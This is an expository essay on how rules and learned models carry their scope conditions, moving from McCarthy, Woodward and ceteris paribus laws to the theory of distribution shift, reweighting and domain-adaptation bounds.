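McCarthy's most ambitious aim was a program that could drop assumptions it had never represented explicitly. The words "on" and "above" presuppose gravity, but a theory of blocks written on Earth is unlikely to state that assumption. McCarthy therefore treats a program's unqualified statements as true in an outer context *c*<sub>0</sub>. The program can step outside *c*<sub>0</sub> into a wider context and relax the assumption there. It can repeat this step forever, which McCarthy considers harmless, but the step is useful only when an assumption needs to change. McCarthy leaves open when a program should take it. People also find it difficult to recognise when an assumption needs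 to change. Jules Verne imagined that travellers to the moon would feel the Earth's pull until a turn-over point and the moon's pull after it, when they would actually float for the whole coasting flight.

### Limits beside the rule

Inside a context, McCarthy's rules appear without any conditions, and the limits are in the sentence around them. Woodward argues for a similar separation in science. He contrasts two ways of handling a rule *G* that holds in a domain *D*. *Exception incorporation* makes *D* part of the rule: "for anything in *D*, *G*". *Independent specification* keeps *G* as it is and adds, as a separate claim, that *G* holds in *D*. Woodward's argument for independent specification has roughly these premises:

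1. A generalisation explains something by answering questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different.
2. A new wording therefore improves an explanation only if it answers more of these questions.
3. Adding the boundary of *D* to the rule usually answers no more of them.
4. To explain a case, people need to know the rule, the initial conditions and that the case lies inside the rule's domain of invariance.
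5. They can know that a case lies inside the domain without knowing exactly where the domain ends.
6. If the boundary were part of the rule, people who did not know the boundary would not know the rule.
7. Scientists have successfully explained many things with rules whose boundaries they did not know.

Woodward concludes that the boundary is not part of the rule.

General relativity illustrates the third premise. Physicists expect its field equations to fail below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. If they fail only there, then "above the Planck length, the field equations hold" has no exceptions. But the equations already explain why the sun bends starlight, and we can use them to calculate how much a heavier sun would bend it. The restriction adds only that the equations are wrong at smaller distances, where a better explanation is needed. A quantum theory of gravity would be a better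 explanation because it would describe what happens at those distances and show why general relativity works so well at larger ones.

Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism illustrate the seventh premise. Nineteenth-century physicists used them to explain a great deal without knowing that they fail at scales where quantum effects matter. If a law had to include its own limits, those physicists would not have known the law, and we would not know most of the laws we use today.

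Anyone who believes that explaining an event means deducing it from an exceptionless law will reject the first premise. The historical premise is harder to reject, because rejecting it means saying that Maxwell's contemporaries explained nothing with his equations. A defender of exceptionless laws could reply that these physicists relied on a true law they could not yet state. Woodward finds it hard to see how information nobody has could make an explanation enlightening.

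Biology has many rules whose limits researchers discover case by case. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each gene of a pair has a one-half probability of entering a given sperm or egg cell. The law fails when there is *meiotic drive*, in which one version of a gene gets into more than half of these cells. One such version is the t-allele, which causes taillessness in house mice. L. C. Dunn, who discovered that it violates Mendel's law, wrote that biologists routinely assume the law, and that direct evidence and "success in application" generally justify the assumption. Biologists can't tell from the law itself which genes will violate it, so they have to examine the population.

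Sometimes writing a limit into a rule would contradict the rule. Rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by assuming that people pursue their own interests efficiently, works better for party leaders than for ordinary voters. The political scientist Morris Fiorina has suggested that it is most useful when the stakes are high and few people are involved. But the theory's own principles give no reason to expect people to be less self-interested when the stakes are low, so it has trouble explaining why most people bother to vote. Woodward adds that Fiorina's limit is vague. Writing a vague limit into a rule would leave the rule without definite content, but stating it separately is often good enough, because a case can fall well inside a boundary that we cannot draw.

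### What someone applying a rule needs to know

Woodward's argument is about explanation, and people who explain something usually already know what happened, whereas people who apply a rule to a new case do not. A biologist who observes that half the offspring of certain mice inherited a gene can explain this by Mendel's law. A breeder who needs to predict how many will inherit it must first decide whether the law holds for that gene. The breeder cannot rely on "success in application" for the first litter, because the result is not yet known. The breeder, unlike the biologist, therefore seems to need to know where the law stops holding.

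The objection is partly right. Woodward's fourth premise already requires people to know that their case lies inside the domain, which is much harder to establish before the outcome than after it. But this does not mean they need to know exactly where the domain ends. Let *D* be the domain in which a rule holds and *K* the cases that the user has good reason to place in *D*. Safe use requires that the new case belong to *K*, which may be much smaller than *D*.

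Suppose an engineer has tested a type of spring at many stretches up to 10 centimetres and found that its pull is proportional to the stretch. The engineer can use this rule for a stretch of 8 centimetres without knowing whether it fails at 12 or at 30. But the engineer has to turn down a design that needs 11 centimetres, even if the rule would have held. An engineer who wants the longest stretch that the spring allows needs to find out where the rule fails.

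A rough, cautious statement of a rule's limits is often enough for applying it, then, and it makes little difference whether the statement is inside the rule or next to it, as long as the user has it. Woodward's nineteenth-century physicist could do without one because the phenomena to be explained were well inside the limits. Someone who receives Maxwell's equations with no record of where they have worked is in a worse position, even though the equations are the same.

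### Limits left tacit

People rely on many rules without stating where those rules hold. Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman's *channel theory*, developed in the 1990s, describes this kind of reasoning. It is a mathematical account of how one thing carries information about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) gives the example of an air traffic controller watching a radar screen, where a dot moves up when a plane flies north. In channel theory, such a regularity is a *constraint*, written *T* ⇒ *T*′, which means that whatever is of type *T* is also of type *T*′.

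Suppose the controller has worked with only one brand of monitor, ACME. The controller's constraints may hold for every ACME monitor and fail for other brands. Barwise and Seligman represent this with a *local logic*, which consists of the things it classifies, a set of constraints, and a set of "normal" instances that are guaranteed to satisfy all the constraints. For the controller, the normal instances are the ACME monitors. No constraint mentions ACME, and the controller may never have thought about brands, so the limit appears only in the theorist's description of the controller.

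The theory can also show when a constraint on one part of a system holds for another part. Each monitoring situation contains a screen, so a constraint that holds for all screens also holds for the screens in monitoring situations. But a constraint that holds for those screens may not hold for all screens. Suppose every control tower screen that shows a moving dot is connected to an aerial. A screen in a shop window could show a moving dot from a recording, without an aerial.

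Leaving the conditions out causes trouble when people combine rules. "If you strike this match, it will light" is a good rule in a dry kitchen, but ordinary logic lets us add a condition and infer that if you soak the match and strike it, it will light. Cavedon (1995), in *A Channel Theoretic Approach to Conditional Reasoning*, showed that Barwise and Seligman's original operations on channels allowed unacceptable inferences of this kind. His remedy keeps the background assumptions out of each channel but orders the channels so that the relations between them encode those assumptions. The person reasoning with a rule need not mention its conditions, but the system must represent them.

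How much must be stated may therefore depend on who receives the rule. Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym (2026), in *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information through Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, rebuild the theory on what a receiver can infer instead of on what is true. In their account, a piece of information comes with a set of basic inference rules, and it reaches the receiver only if those rules and the receiver's existing ones are together enough to derive it. Applied to limits, this suggests that a controller training another controller on the same ACME monitors can leave out the brand, but would need to include it when sending the instructions to an airport with different equipment.

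### Exceptions without end

Stating every limit of a generalisation may be impossible. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* and illustrated it with the well-known *Missionaries and Cannibals* puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody said there was no bridge. After we exclude bridges, the same person suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When we explain the intended solution, they object that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

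We could keep adding conditions to a generalisation, but there would always be another. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, reports that some writers think an exact statement of the regularity behind a hedged law would have to be infinitely long. A rule with a very long list of conditions would also be nearly useless, because its user would have to check every one before acting on it.

McCarthy's solution, *circumscription*, replaces the list with one general condition. The rule becomes "a boat can carry people across a river unless something prevents it". The program then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has been given, together with common sense. If nothing implies a leak, the program concludes that the boat will work. If a leak is later added to those facts, the program withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary deduction, adding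 a premise never invalidates a proof. Logics in which new information can remove a conclusion are called *nonmonotonic*.

One could instead assign a low probability to bridges and sea monsters. McCarthy replies that we think of the normal case before we consider such possibilities, so we do not yet have a set of outcomes to assign probabilities to. This describes well how people solve puzzles, but it does not show that the normal case is likely, as McCarthy recognises. Puzzles follow a convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what they mention, whereas he says that assuming this on a real river bank gives only a hypothesis. Circumscription lets a program act without an endless list of exceptions, but the program is then wrong whenever there is an exception it has no information about.

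Another difficulty with explicit limits is that they need evidence too. "This rule holds in *D*" itself generalises from observed cases in *D* to unobserved ones, so it may have limits of its own. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, two critics of rational choice theory, list five conditions under which they expect the theory to do well, such as high stakes and a clear range of options. They call the list an empirical conjecture that may be wrong. Any statement of the conditions under which the list is right would also need evidence, and so on.

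This regress looks like the one that McCarthy considers harmless, but his concerns only what a program can write down. A program can easily write *ist*(*c*<sub>0</sub>, *ist*(*c*, *p*)) and can stop at any point, whereas a person who stops giving evidence has left something unsupported. In practice people stop at a condition that they have no particular reason to doubt, as when an engineer states the range of stretches tested but not that the tests took place on Earth. So every stated limit relies on others that nobody has stated. Since no generalisation could carry *all* its limits, this counts against demanding that it do so, but not against stating the limits that people have found to matter.

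### Whether "other things being equal" says anything

If a complete list is impossible, one can write "other things being equal" instead. In its literal, *comparative* sense, the phrase requires other factors to stay the same. "Other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" compares drivers who differ only in blood alcohol. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, researchers can test such claims without knowing what the other factors are. If they randomly divide people into two groups and change one variable in one group, the groups will otherwise differ only by chance or through side effects of the change. As with the drug trial, the test strongly supports the claim only for the population the people came from.

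In its *exclusive* sense, "other things being equal" requires disturbing factors to be absent. Critics object that the rule "planets move in ellipses" is false without this phrase, because other planets disturb the orbit, but that adding it seems to make the rule impossible to contradict, because any departure from an ellipse would count as an exception.

Pietroski and Rey compare the phrase "other things being equal" to a cheque, because whoever uses it promises to explain each exception by a factor for which there is independent evidence. For a rule that *A*s are *B*s, every *A* must either be a *B* or fail to be one because of a factor that people can confirm by something other than the failure itself. The rule must also explain something. When a planet leaves its ellipse, astronomers may blame an unseen body, but they have to find other signs of it. If they can't, they have broken the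 promise. Asserting the rule is therefore risky, so the rule is not empty, even though nobody has to list its exceptions in advance.

But the test is too permissive. John Earman and John Roberts point out that "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity" passes it. A wooden ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure, which chemists can examine independently, explains why. Every exception can be explained this way, so the rule passes even though shape has nothing to do with conduction. Gerhard Schurz proved that the test requires little more than that each outcome have some identifiable deterministic cause. Woodward makes a related objection, using the example "all humans with normal brains speak English with a southern US accent". Some complex set of conditions, including early exposure to that accent, would make this true without exception, yet nobody would call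 it a law.

Woodward's own test handles such examples better because it involves changing the things the rule mentions and seeing what happens. For example, a copper ball still conducts electricity after we hammer it flat. Pietroski and Rey's condition guards against invented excuses for a rule's failures, but it cannot show that the rule was worth defending.

Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, gives another defence of the phrase "ceteris paribus". He argues that it has a definite meaning when the people who use it share an understanding of what counts as a disturbing factor. His main example is the chemical law that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace some of its aluminium atoms at random, and the amount of chromium relative to oxygen can differ fivefold between samples. Long-chain molecules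 such as polyoxyethylene are also exceptions because the chains vary in length. Chemists can therefore say that the law holds "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that".

Lange argues that "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer" is no more exact than an exception for compounds that resemble ruby or polyoxyethylene in relevant ways, because people understand "network solid" by knowing in what respects a thing must resemble ruby. The technical wording also fits the exceptions less well. DNA does not have fixed proportions, since its molecules vary in length and in the mixture of their subunits. But it is not a network solid, because it comes in separate molecules, and Lange argues that it is not strictly a polymer, because its subunits are not all identical. The wording based on resemblance covers DNA, which is like ruby in one relevant way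 and polyoxyethylene in another.

Earman and Roberts object that such a phrase would let scientists quietly change what counts as interference whenever the data went against them. Lange answers that explicit wording does not prevent this either, since scientists could just as quietly decide to call DNA a polymer. In both cases, others can guard against such changes by asking for reasons. Lange contrasts this with the case of Jones, who claims that he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal, and excludes muddy tracks and injured legs "or something like that". When Jones fails on a good track in good health, he blames the fact that it was the third Sunday in March. That is not like mud in any way that matters to running, so his clause has no definite meaning.

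Lange also denies that scientists need to know every disturbing factor. When they discovered Boyle's law, they did not know that attraction between gas molecules affects pressure. They needed to know only the factors that occur often enough, and cause large enough errors, to matter for their purposes. A comet that destroyed the economy could stop a price from falling when supply increases, but economists can ignore comets. On this view, a rule's limits depend partly on its intended use, and a law can be reliable even if it is not strictly true when all recognised disturbing factors are absent.

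This answers the charge of emptiness for people with the relevant training, but offers less to anyone without it. A reader who has never heard of ruby's structure cannot tell whether olivine is "something like that". (It is, because iron and magnesium can replace each other in it.) In *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, Kowalenko proposes replacing the clause with conditions taken from the statistical regression model that researchers used to interpret the data behind the rule. An outsider could read these conditions in the published study. But a regression model includes only variables that the researchers measured, so it would omit a condition that was the same for everyone in the study.

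### Learning where a rule applies

When a prediction fails, the learner has to decide whether the rule was wrong or was a good rule used in the wrong place, and a single failure is usually consistent with both. Bruce Edmonds (2001), in *Learning Appropriate Contexts*, suggests how a learning program could tell them apart. He modifies genetic programming, which produces formulas by repeatedly varying and selecting them, so that formulas compete within local parts of a problem. Different "species" of formula then develop in different parts. Where many formulas work in roughly the same part, the program can treat that part as a context.

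Grouping rules that share a context makes the diagnosis possible. If one or a few rules fail while the others still work, Edmonds recommends correcting or removing those that failed. If most fail at once, the program should keep the rules and narrow the context to exclude the new conditions. Suppose the air traffic controller has ten rules about ACME monitors. If one fails on a new monitor, that rule was probably bad, but if nine fail, the monitor is probably of another kind.

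The method does not work for a learner who has only one rule, and it can mislead even a learner who has ten. For example, only one of the controller's rules may depend on the frequency of the electricity supply. In a country with a different frequency, only that rule will fail, and the controller will discard it even though it worked in the original country. Still, other rules from the same context can provide evidence that the context has changed.

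People also attach rules to contexts without being told to, and sometimes to the wrong ones. In *Knowledge Partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experienced bushfire commanders to predict how simulated fires would spread when the wind pushed one way and the slope favoured the other. The commanders nearly always expected a fire to follow the wind when it was described as one that had to be brought under control. When a physically identical fire was described as a back burn, which firefighters light to use up the fuel in a larger fire's path, the commanders expected it to go uphill against the wind. They had two contradictory rules, and the description of the fire's purpose determined which one they used.

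*Simplified Learning in Complex Situations* (Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang, 2002) reports the same effect in people with no such experience. Participants learned to use one quantity to predict a second, and the two were related by a curve that changed direction. Each example also had one of two context labels, one used mostly for the rising part of the curve and the other mostly for the falling part. The labels were unnecessary because the first quantity determined the second, but many participants still learned a separate, simpler rule for each label.

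Suppose the curve is *y* = (*x* − 5)², and blue labels go with values of *x* below 5. Someone who has learned that "*y* falls as *x* rises" in blue cases will do well on most of them. But that person will predict a value below zero for a blue case with *x* = 8, when the correct value is 9. The participants did not divide their knowledge this way when the relation was a rising straight line, which suggests that they do it to make a difficult task easier.

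In *Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization*, Yang and Lewandowsky (2004) found a similar division when people sorted items into categories. Those who divided their knowledge did not use in one context what they had shown they knew in the other.

These learners had tacitly limited where their rules applied, and the limits were wrong. Edmonds's method would not have corrected them during training, because it reacts to errors, and a rule that depends on an irrelevant label makes few errors as long as the label and the relevant quantity go together. The experimenters exposed the mistake by showing people familiar values with the other label.

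## Distribution shift and what can be guaranteed under it

By giving people familiar values with the other label, the experimenters changed how often each combination of value and label occurred, but not the right answer for each combination. Machine learning researchers call this *covariate shift*. They have proved theorems about how well a model can do under this and other kinds of distribution shift. Each theorem's scope condition is an assumption about how the training and deployment distributions are related. People can check some of these assumptions before they use a model, but not others.

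### Which part of the distribution changes

Let *x* be the recorded features of a case and *y* the correct answer. Their joint probability splits in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Researchers name a shift after the part that changes:

- In *covariate shift*, *P*(*x*) changes but *P*(*y* | *x*) does not. A hospital may start to treat older patients, while patients with the same records remain equally likely to have a disease.
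- In *label shift*, *P*(*y*) changes but *P*(*x* | *y*) does not. In an epidemic, more patients have influenza, but it causes the same symptoms as before.
- In *concept shift*, *P*(*y* | *x*) changes. Doctors may adopt a new definition of a disease, so that the same record leads to a different diagnosis.

Label shift usually changes *P*(*y* | *x*) as well. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones. On a ward where half the patients are sick, 82% of the people it flags are sick. At a clinic where only 10% are sick, the test flags 9 sick and 18 healthy people in every 100, so only a third of those it flags are sick. An analyst who mistook this for covariate shift would expect the figure to stay at 82%.

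The right assumption often depends on what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease plausibly keeps its symptoms as it spreads, as label shift assumes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that causation runs the other way in weather forecasting. Today's atmospheric conditions lead to tomorrow's rain, so label shift makes no sense there. Richens and Everitt showed that even unlimited data from one training distribution generally cannot reveal the direction of causation.

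Unlabelled cases can still provide evidence against label shift. If only the share of sick patients has changed, the test should flag between 20% and 90% of the clinic's patients, apart from chance variation. If it flags 27%, solving 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.27 gives *q*, the share of sick patients, as 10%. If it flags 5%, something else must have changed. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends a standard algorithm for estimating such shares. It also reports the criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone is enough to describe many common tasks, and analyses a broader assumption that covers both.

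Concept shift can be undefined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a distribution fixes *P*(*y* | *x*) only for inputs that can occur in it. A cook on the coast never meets an air pressure of 70 kilopascals, so the coastal distribution contains no boiling point at that pressure to compare with the one on the mountain. Chen and Xia instead pair training inputs with nearby deployment inputs and measure how much the answers differ within each pair. This bounds the deployment error of any model whose output does not change too steeply with its input. However, estimating the concept part of the shift requires labelled cases from the deployment distribution.

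### Reweighting

Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases from group A and 60% of cases from group B. On test data that are 90% A and 10% B, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If it is then used on data that are 30% A and 70% B, its accuracy falls to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

Someone who has only the test data and the new shares can estimate the second figure by *reweighting*. This means giving each test case a weight equal to its group's share in use divided by its share in the test. Suppose the test data contain 900 cases from A, of which the model gets 855 right, and 100 from B, of which it gets 60 right. Each A case has a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and each B case a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7. The estimate is then

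$$\frac{\tfrac13\times 855+7\times 60}{1000}=\frac{285+420}{1000}=70.5\%.$$

The calculation has the same form as the one that carried a drug trial's result to an older population. In general, with *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) for the probability of an input in training and in deployment, the error in use is

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right],$$

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this correction in 2000. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) describes it as the standard way to get an unbiased estimate of test error under covariate shift. Under label shift, the weights are ratios of class frequencies, such as the share of sick patients in use divided by their share in training.

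Researchers also use these weights in training. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to the curve *y* = (*x* − 5)², and most of the examples have *x* below 5. The line will slope downward. If the model will be used mostly on values above 5, giving more weight to the few examples there makes the line slope upward instead. Weighting helps less when the model is flexible enough to fit the whole curve.

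Reweighting cannot add evidence about group B. In the example, the estimate for use depends mostly on 100 cases. Its standard error, the typical size of an error due to chance, is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the original test score. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that the method can be unstable in finite samples for similar reasons, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses problems where the weights have no upper limit. If only one test case in 1,000 came from B, it would have a weight of 700 and would almost determine the estimate by itself. If no test cases came from B, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

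Reweighting also fails if nobody recorded which group each case came from, or if the model's accuracy within a group changes. Suppose the model is right on only 40% of cases from B in the new setting. Its overall accuracy there is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5%, but the reweighted estimate is still 70.5%, because it uses the accuracy on B measured in the original test data.

Reweighting thus works only if every group in the new setting appears in the test data and the model's accuracy within each group stays the same. People can check the first condition with unlabelled cases from the new setting, but checking the second requires labelling some of those cases.

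### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not assume that the right answer for each input stays the same. They considered a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to work for a new user, whose email is different and who may disagree with the others about what counts as spam. For every rule *h* in a class *H* of rules that the learner can choose from, they proved that

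$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

The first term on the right is the error on the training distribution. In Zhao's account, the other two terms limit how much error the change of distribution can add.

The divergence *d*(*P*, *Q*) measures how differently pairs of rules behave on the two distributions:

$$d(P,Q)=2\max_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_P[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\right|.$$

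If two filters disagree on 5% of current users' messages and 25% of the new user's, the divergence is at least 0.4. The divergence depends only on inputs, so people can estimate it without labels.

The best joint error λ is the smallest value of *R*<sub>*P*</sub>(*h*) + *R*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*h*) for any rule *h* in *H*. It is small if a single filter would work well for both the current users and the new one. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else calls spam, and nothing in a message shows who received it, no such filter exists and λ is large.

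The proof has four steps:

1. Let *h*\* be the rule with the smallest joint error. When *h* is wrong about a case in use, either *h*\* is wrong as well or the two rules disagree. So *R*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*h*) is at most *R*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*h*\*) plus the rate at which they disagree in use.
2. By the definition of the divergence, the rules disagree in use at most ½*d*(*P*, *Q*) more often than in training.
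3. When they disagree about a training case, at least one of them is wrong. They therefore disagree in training at a rate of at most *R*<sub>*P*</sub>(*h*) + *R*<sub>*P*</sub>(*h*\*).
4. Adding these up gives the bound, because *R*<sub>*P*</sub>(*h*\*) + *R*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*h*\*) = λ.

With a training error of 3%, a half-divergence of 10 points and a λ of 4%, the filter's error for the new user is at most 17%.

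In practice, the upper bound on the deployment error rate is rarely low. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the best such classifier misclassifies a share *a* of the training inputs and *b* of the deployment inputs, half the divergence is 1 − *a* − *b*. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of each gives 0.8, so the upper bound on the deployment error rate is at least 80%. The two sources are often easy to tell apart, since emails contain names and photographs from different cameras have different colours.

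The estimate also needs an allowance for chance, which is large even for simple rules. It depends on the *VC dimension* of *H*, the largest number of cases that rules in *H* can label in every possible way. Straight boundaries in nine features have a VC dimension of 10. With 100,000 unlabelled cases from each source and 95% confidence, the theorem's allowance for them is still about 20 points.

For the photographs with red and yellow pixels, the half-divergence is 1, the worst possible value, because the rules *x* and *x* ⊕ *y* always agree when the pixel is red and always disagree when it is yellow. The bound therefore permits an error rate of 100%. In use, *x* ⊕ *y* does have that error rate, while *x* makes no errors. The bound has to hold for every rule in the class, so it is no lower for a learner that prefers *x*.

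Even when the divergence is small, the bound helps only if λ is also small. People cannot check this scope condition without labels from the deployment distribution. The theorem explains why a few such labels are useful. A learner can give weight α to its error on the deployment examples and 1 − α to its error on the training examples. The weighted error then differs from the error in use by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ), so with α = 0.8 the possible gap is a fifth of what it is with training examples alone. But a high weight on a few examples makes the estimate noisy. When Ben-David and colleagues classified the sentiment of texts, an intermediate weight did better than using only one source or weighting all examples equally.

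### What no method can guarantee

A better algorithm would not remove the need for such assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that have labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases. They considered three assumptions:

- the inputs in training and deployment are similar;
- some rule in the class has a low error on both distributions;
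- the shift is a covariate shift.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) considers three assumptions: the training and test inputs have similar distributions, some classifier in the hypothesis class has low error on both, and the probability of each label given the input is the same in both (covariate shift). The paper proves that if we drop either of the first two, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining two. Covariate shift is therefore a rather weak assumption, though a popular one.

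The coloured pixels show why similar inputs matter. Suppose the right label is always *x*, the animal in the photograph, in one world and always *x* ⊕ *y* in another. In each world, the relation between photographs and labels is the same in training and in use, so the shift is a covariate shift, and a perfect rule exists. But if all the labelled photographs have red pixels and all the unlabelled ones have yellow pixels, a learner receives the same data in both worlds. Any label it gives an unlabelled photograph will therefore be right in one world and wrong in the other.

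The same paper also shows that some pairs of tasks look identical in the data available for training, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other. So even a learner given all the input frequencies cannot always determine whether to reweight.

The training and deployment distributions must be very similar for a learner to need few examples. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about the two distributions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the deployment distribution, which often cost much less than labelled ones.

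### The weight ratio

Aaronson and colleagues start from the idea that an error which is common in use should not have been almost invisible in training. They define the *weight ratio*, for an error level ε, as

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\min_{E:\;Q(E)\ge\varepsilon}\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)},$$

where *E* ranges over all sets of inputs that make up at least a share ε of the deployment distribution. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) In the example of groups A and B, cases from B make up 10% of the training distribution and 70% of the deployment distribution. No set of inputs becomes more than seven times as common, provided the mix within each group stays the same, so the ratio is 1/7.

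If a rule is wrong on at least a share ε of cases in use, it is wrong on at least a share ρε of training cases. A learner can therefore keep the error in use below 5% by keeping the training error below 5%/7, or about 0.7%. The theorem says how many examples are enough for this. If the true rule is in the class *H* and applies in both settings, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in *H* that fits all *m* training examples has an error of at most ε in use, as long as

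$$m\ge \frac{C\,\mathrm{VC}(H)}{\varepsilon\rho}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon\rho}.$$

Here *C* is a constant. With a ratio of 1/7, a learner needs somewhat more than seven times as many examples as it would without a shift.

The scope condition requires the ratio to be above zero, so that training leaves out nothing common in use. People can check this for groups they have thought of, but the definition covers every possible set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues rejected a similar measure partly because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The condition also fails in most of the cases that interest Aaronson and colleagues. For example, every photograph in the deployment distribution has a yellow pixel and none in the training distribution does, so the ratio is zero.

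### Matching only the features that matter

Their next theorem does cover some deployment distributions whose inputs never occur in training. Suppose each input has *n* features, and call a rule *k*-sparse if it depends on at most *k* of them. Let *f* be the true rule and *h* the learned rule, both *k*-sparse, and let *A* be the set of features that at least one of them uses. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor,

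$$m\approx\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon}$$

training examples are enough. With high probability, every *k*-sparse rule that fits them has an error of at most ε on any deployment distribution in which the features in *A* have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features may change in any way at all. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the rules once someone has fixed which *k* features they use, and *k* log *n* is the cost of searching for those features. This cost grows slowly: it only doubles when the number of features rises from a thousand to a million.

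The proof relies on the fact that whether *f* and *h* disagree about a case depends only on the features in *A*. If those features have the same distribution in training and in use, the two rules disagree equally often in both. The ordinary theorem for a single distribution then bounds how often they disagree.

A learned rule can fail even when the features of the true rule keep their distribution. Suppose the true rule is *f* = *x*₁, and a second feature *x*₂ is 0 throughout training, like the pixel that was always red. The learned rule *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ then fits every training example. If *x*₂ is 1 throughout deployment, the learned rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of *x*₁ has not changed. The theorem does not rule this out, because *A* contains *x*₂, whose distribution has changed. A learner limited to one feature could not have chosen this rule and would have to use *x*₁.

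A bias towards few features favours "green" over "grue" because "grue" also depends on the time. If a learner limited to one feature has to tell green emeralds from blue sapphires, the theorem's guarantee applies at all later times, as long as the ratio of emeralds to sapphires stays the same.

But this holds only if the true rule also uses just one feature. If emeralds really were grue, the green rule would fit all the data and then fail. The theorem shows that sparse rules carry over if the world is sparse, but not that the world is sparse. It also depends on the choice of features. Aaronson and colleagues reduce this dependence with a version for rules that use a few directions in the space of features, so that rotating the axes makes no difference, though the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to *n* instead of its logarithm. But replacing "green" with "grue" is not a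 rotation, so Goodman's objection about vocabulary remains.

Sparsity also does not help when a misleading feature is just as simple as the right one. Suppose all the cats in the training photographs are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors. The rules "it is a cat if it looks like one" and "it is a cat if it is indoors" each use one feature and fit equally well. If the learner picks the second, the theorem applies only to places where cats are indoors and dogs are outdoors.

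With imperfect rules, the best joint error comes back. If the smallest training error in the class is opt, and the weight ratio on the features in *A* is at least *r*, the error in use is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon .$$

For example, an opt of 2%, a λ of 5% and an *r* of 1/2 give 14% plus ε.

Aaronson and colleagues also tested how sparsity affects a real model. They used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, training the model on California and testing it on Texas. A penalty on the model's coefficients controlled how many of the 711 data columns it used. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for people above the threshold and the accuracy for people below it.

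| Columns used (average) | New cases from California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Increasing the number of columns from 102 to 702 hardly changed the score in California but lowered it by more than nine points in Texas. Tests on Californians alone would have given no reason to prefer the sparser model. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association, not a test of the theorem, because they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which features the true rule uses.

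Because people do not know the true rule, they can only partly check the theorem's scope condition. They can see which features a sparse learned rule uses and use unlabelled cases to check whether those features are distributed differently in the new setting, but they cannot do the same for the true rule's features. For the cook, the true rule includes air pressure, whose distribution differs on the mountain, so the theorem gives no guarantee there, however many features the cook ignores.

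### Relationships that hold in several environments

With data from several places (the training environments), a learner can look for relationships that are the same in all of them. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method for this called *invariant risk minimisation*. The learner chooses a function φ that summarises each input and a predictor *w* that uses the summary. It minimises the total training error while requiring *w* to be the best possible predictor from φ in each environment separately.

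Suppose photographs of cats and dogs come from two cities, with as many cats as dogs in each. Shape identifies the animal correctly 75% of the time in both cities. Background (indoors for cats, outdoors for dogs) is right 90% of the time in the first city and 70% in the second. A learner that pools the photographs and may use only one clue will choose background, which is right 80% of the time on average. This learner does very badly in a third city where background is right only 20% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation rejects background because the chance that an indoor animal is a cat is 90% in one city and 70% in the other, so no single predictor based on background is best in both. It keeps shape, and is right 75% of the time in the third city if shape works equally well there.

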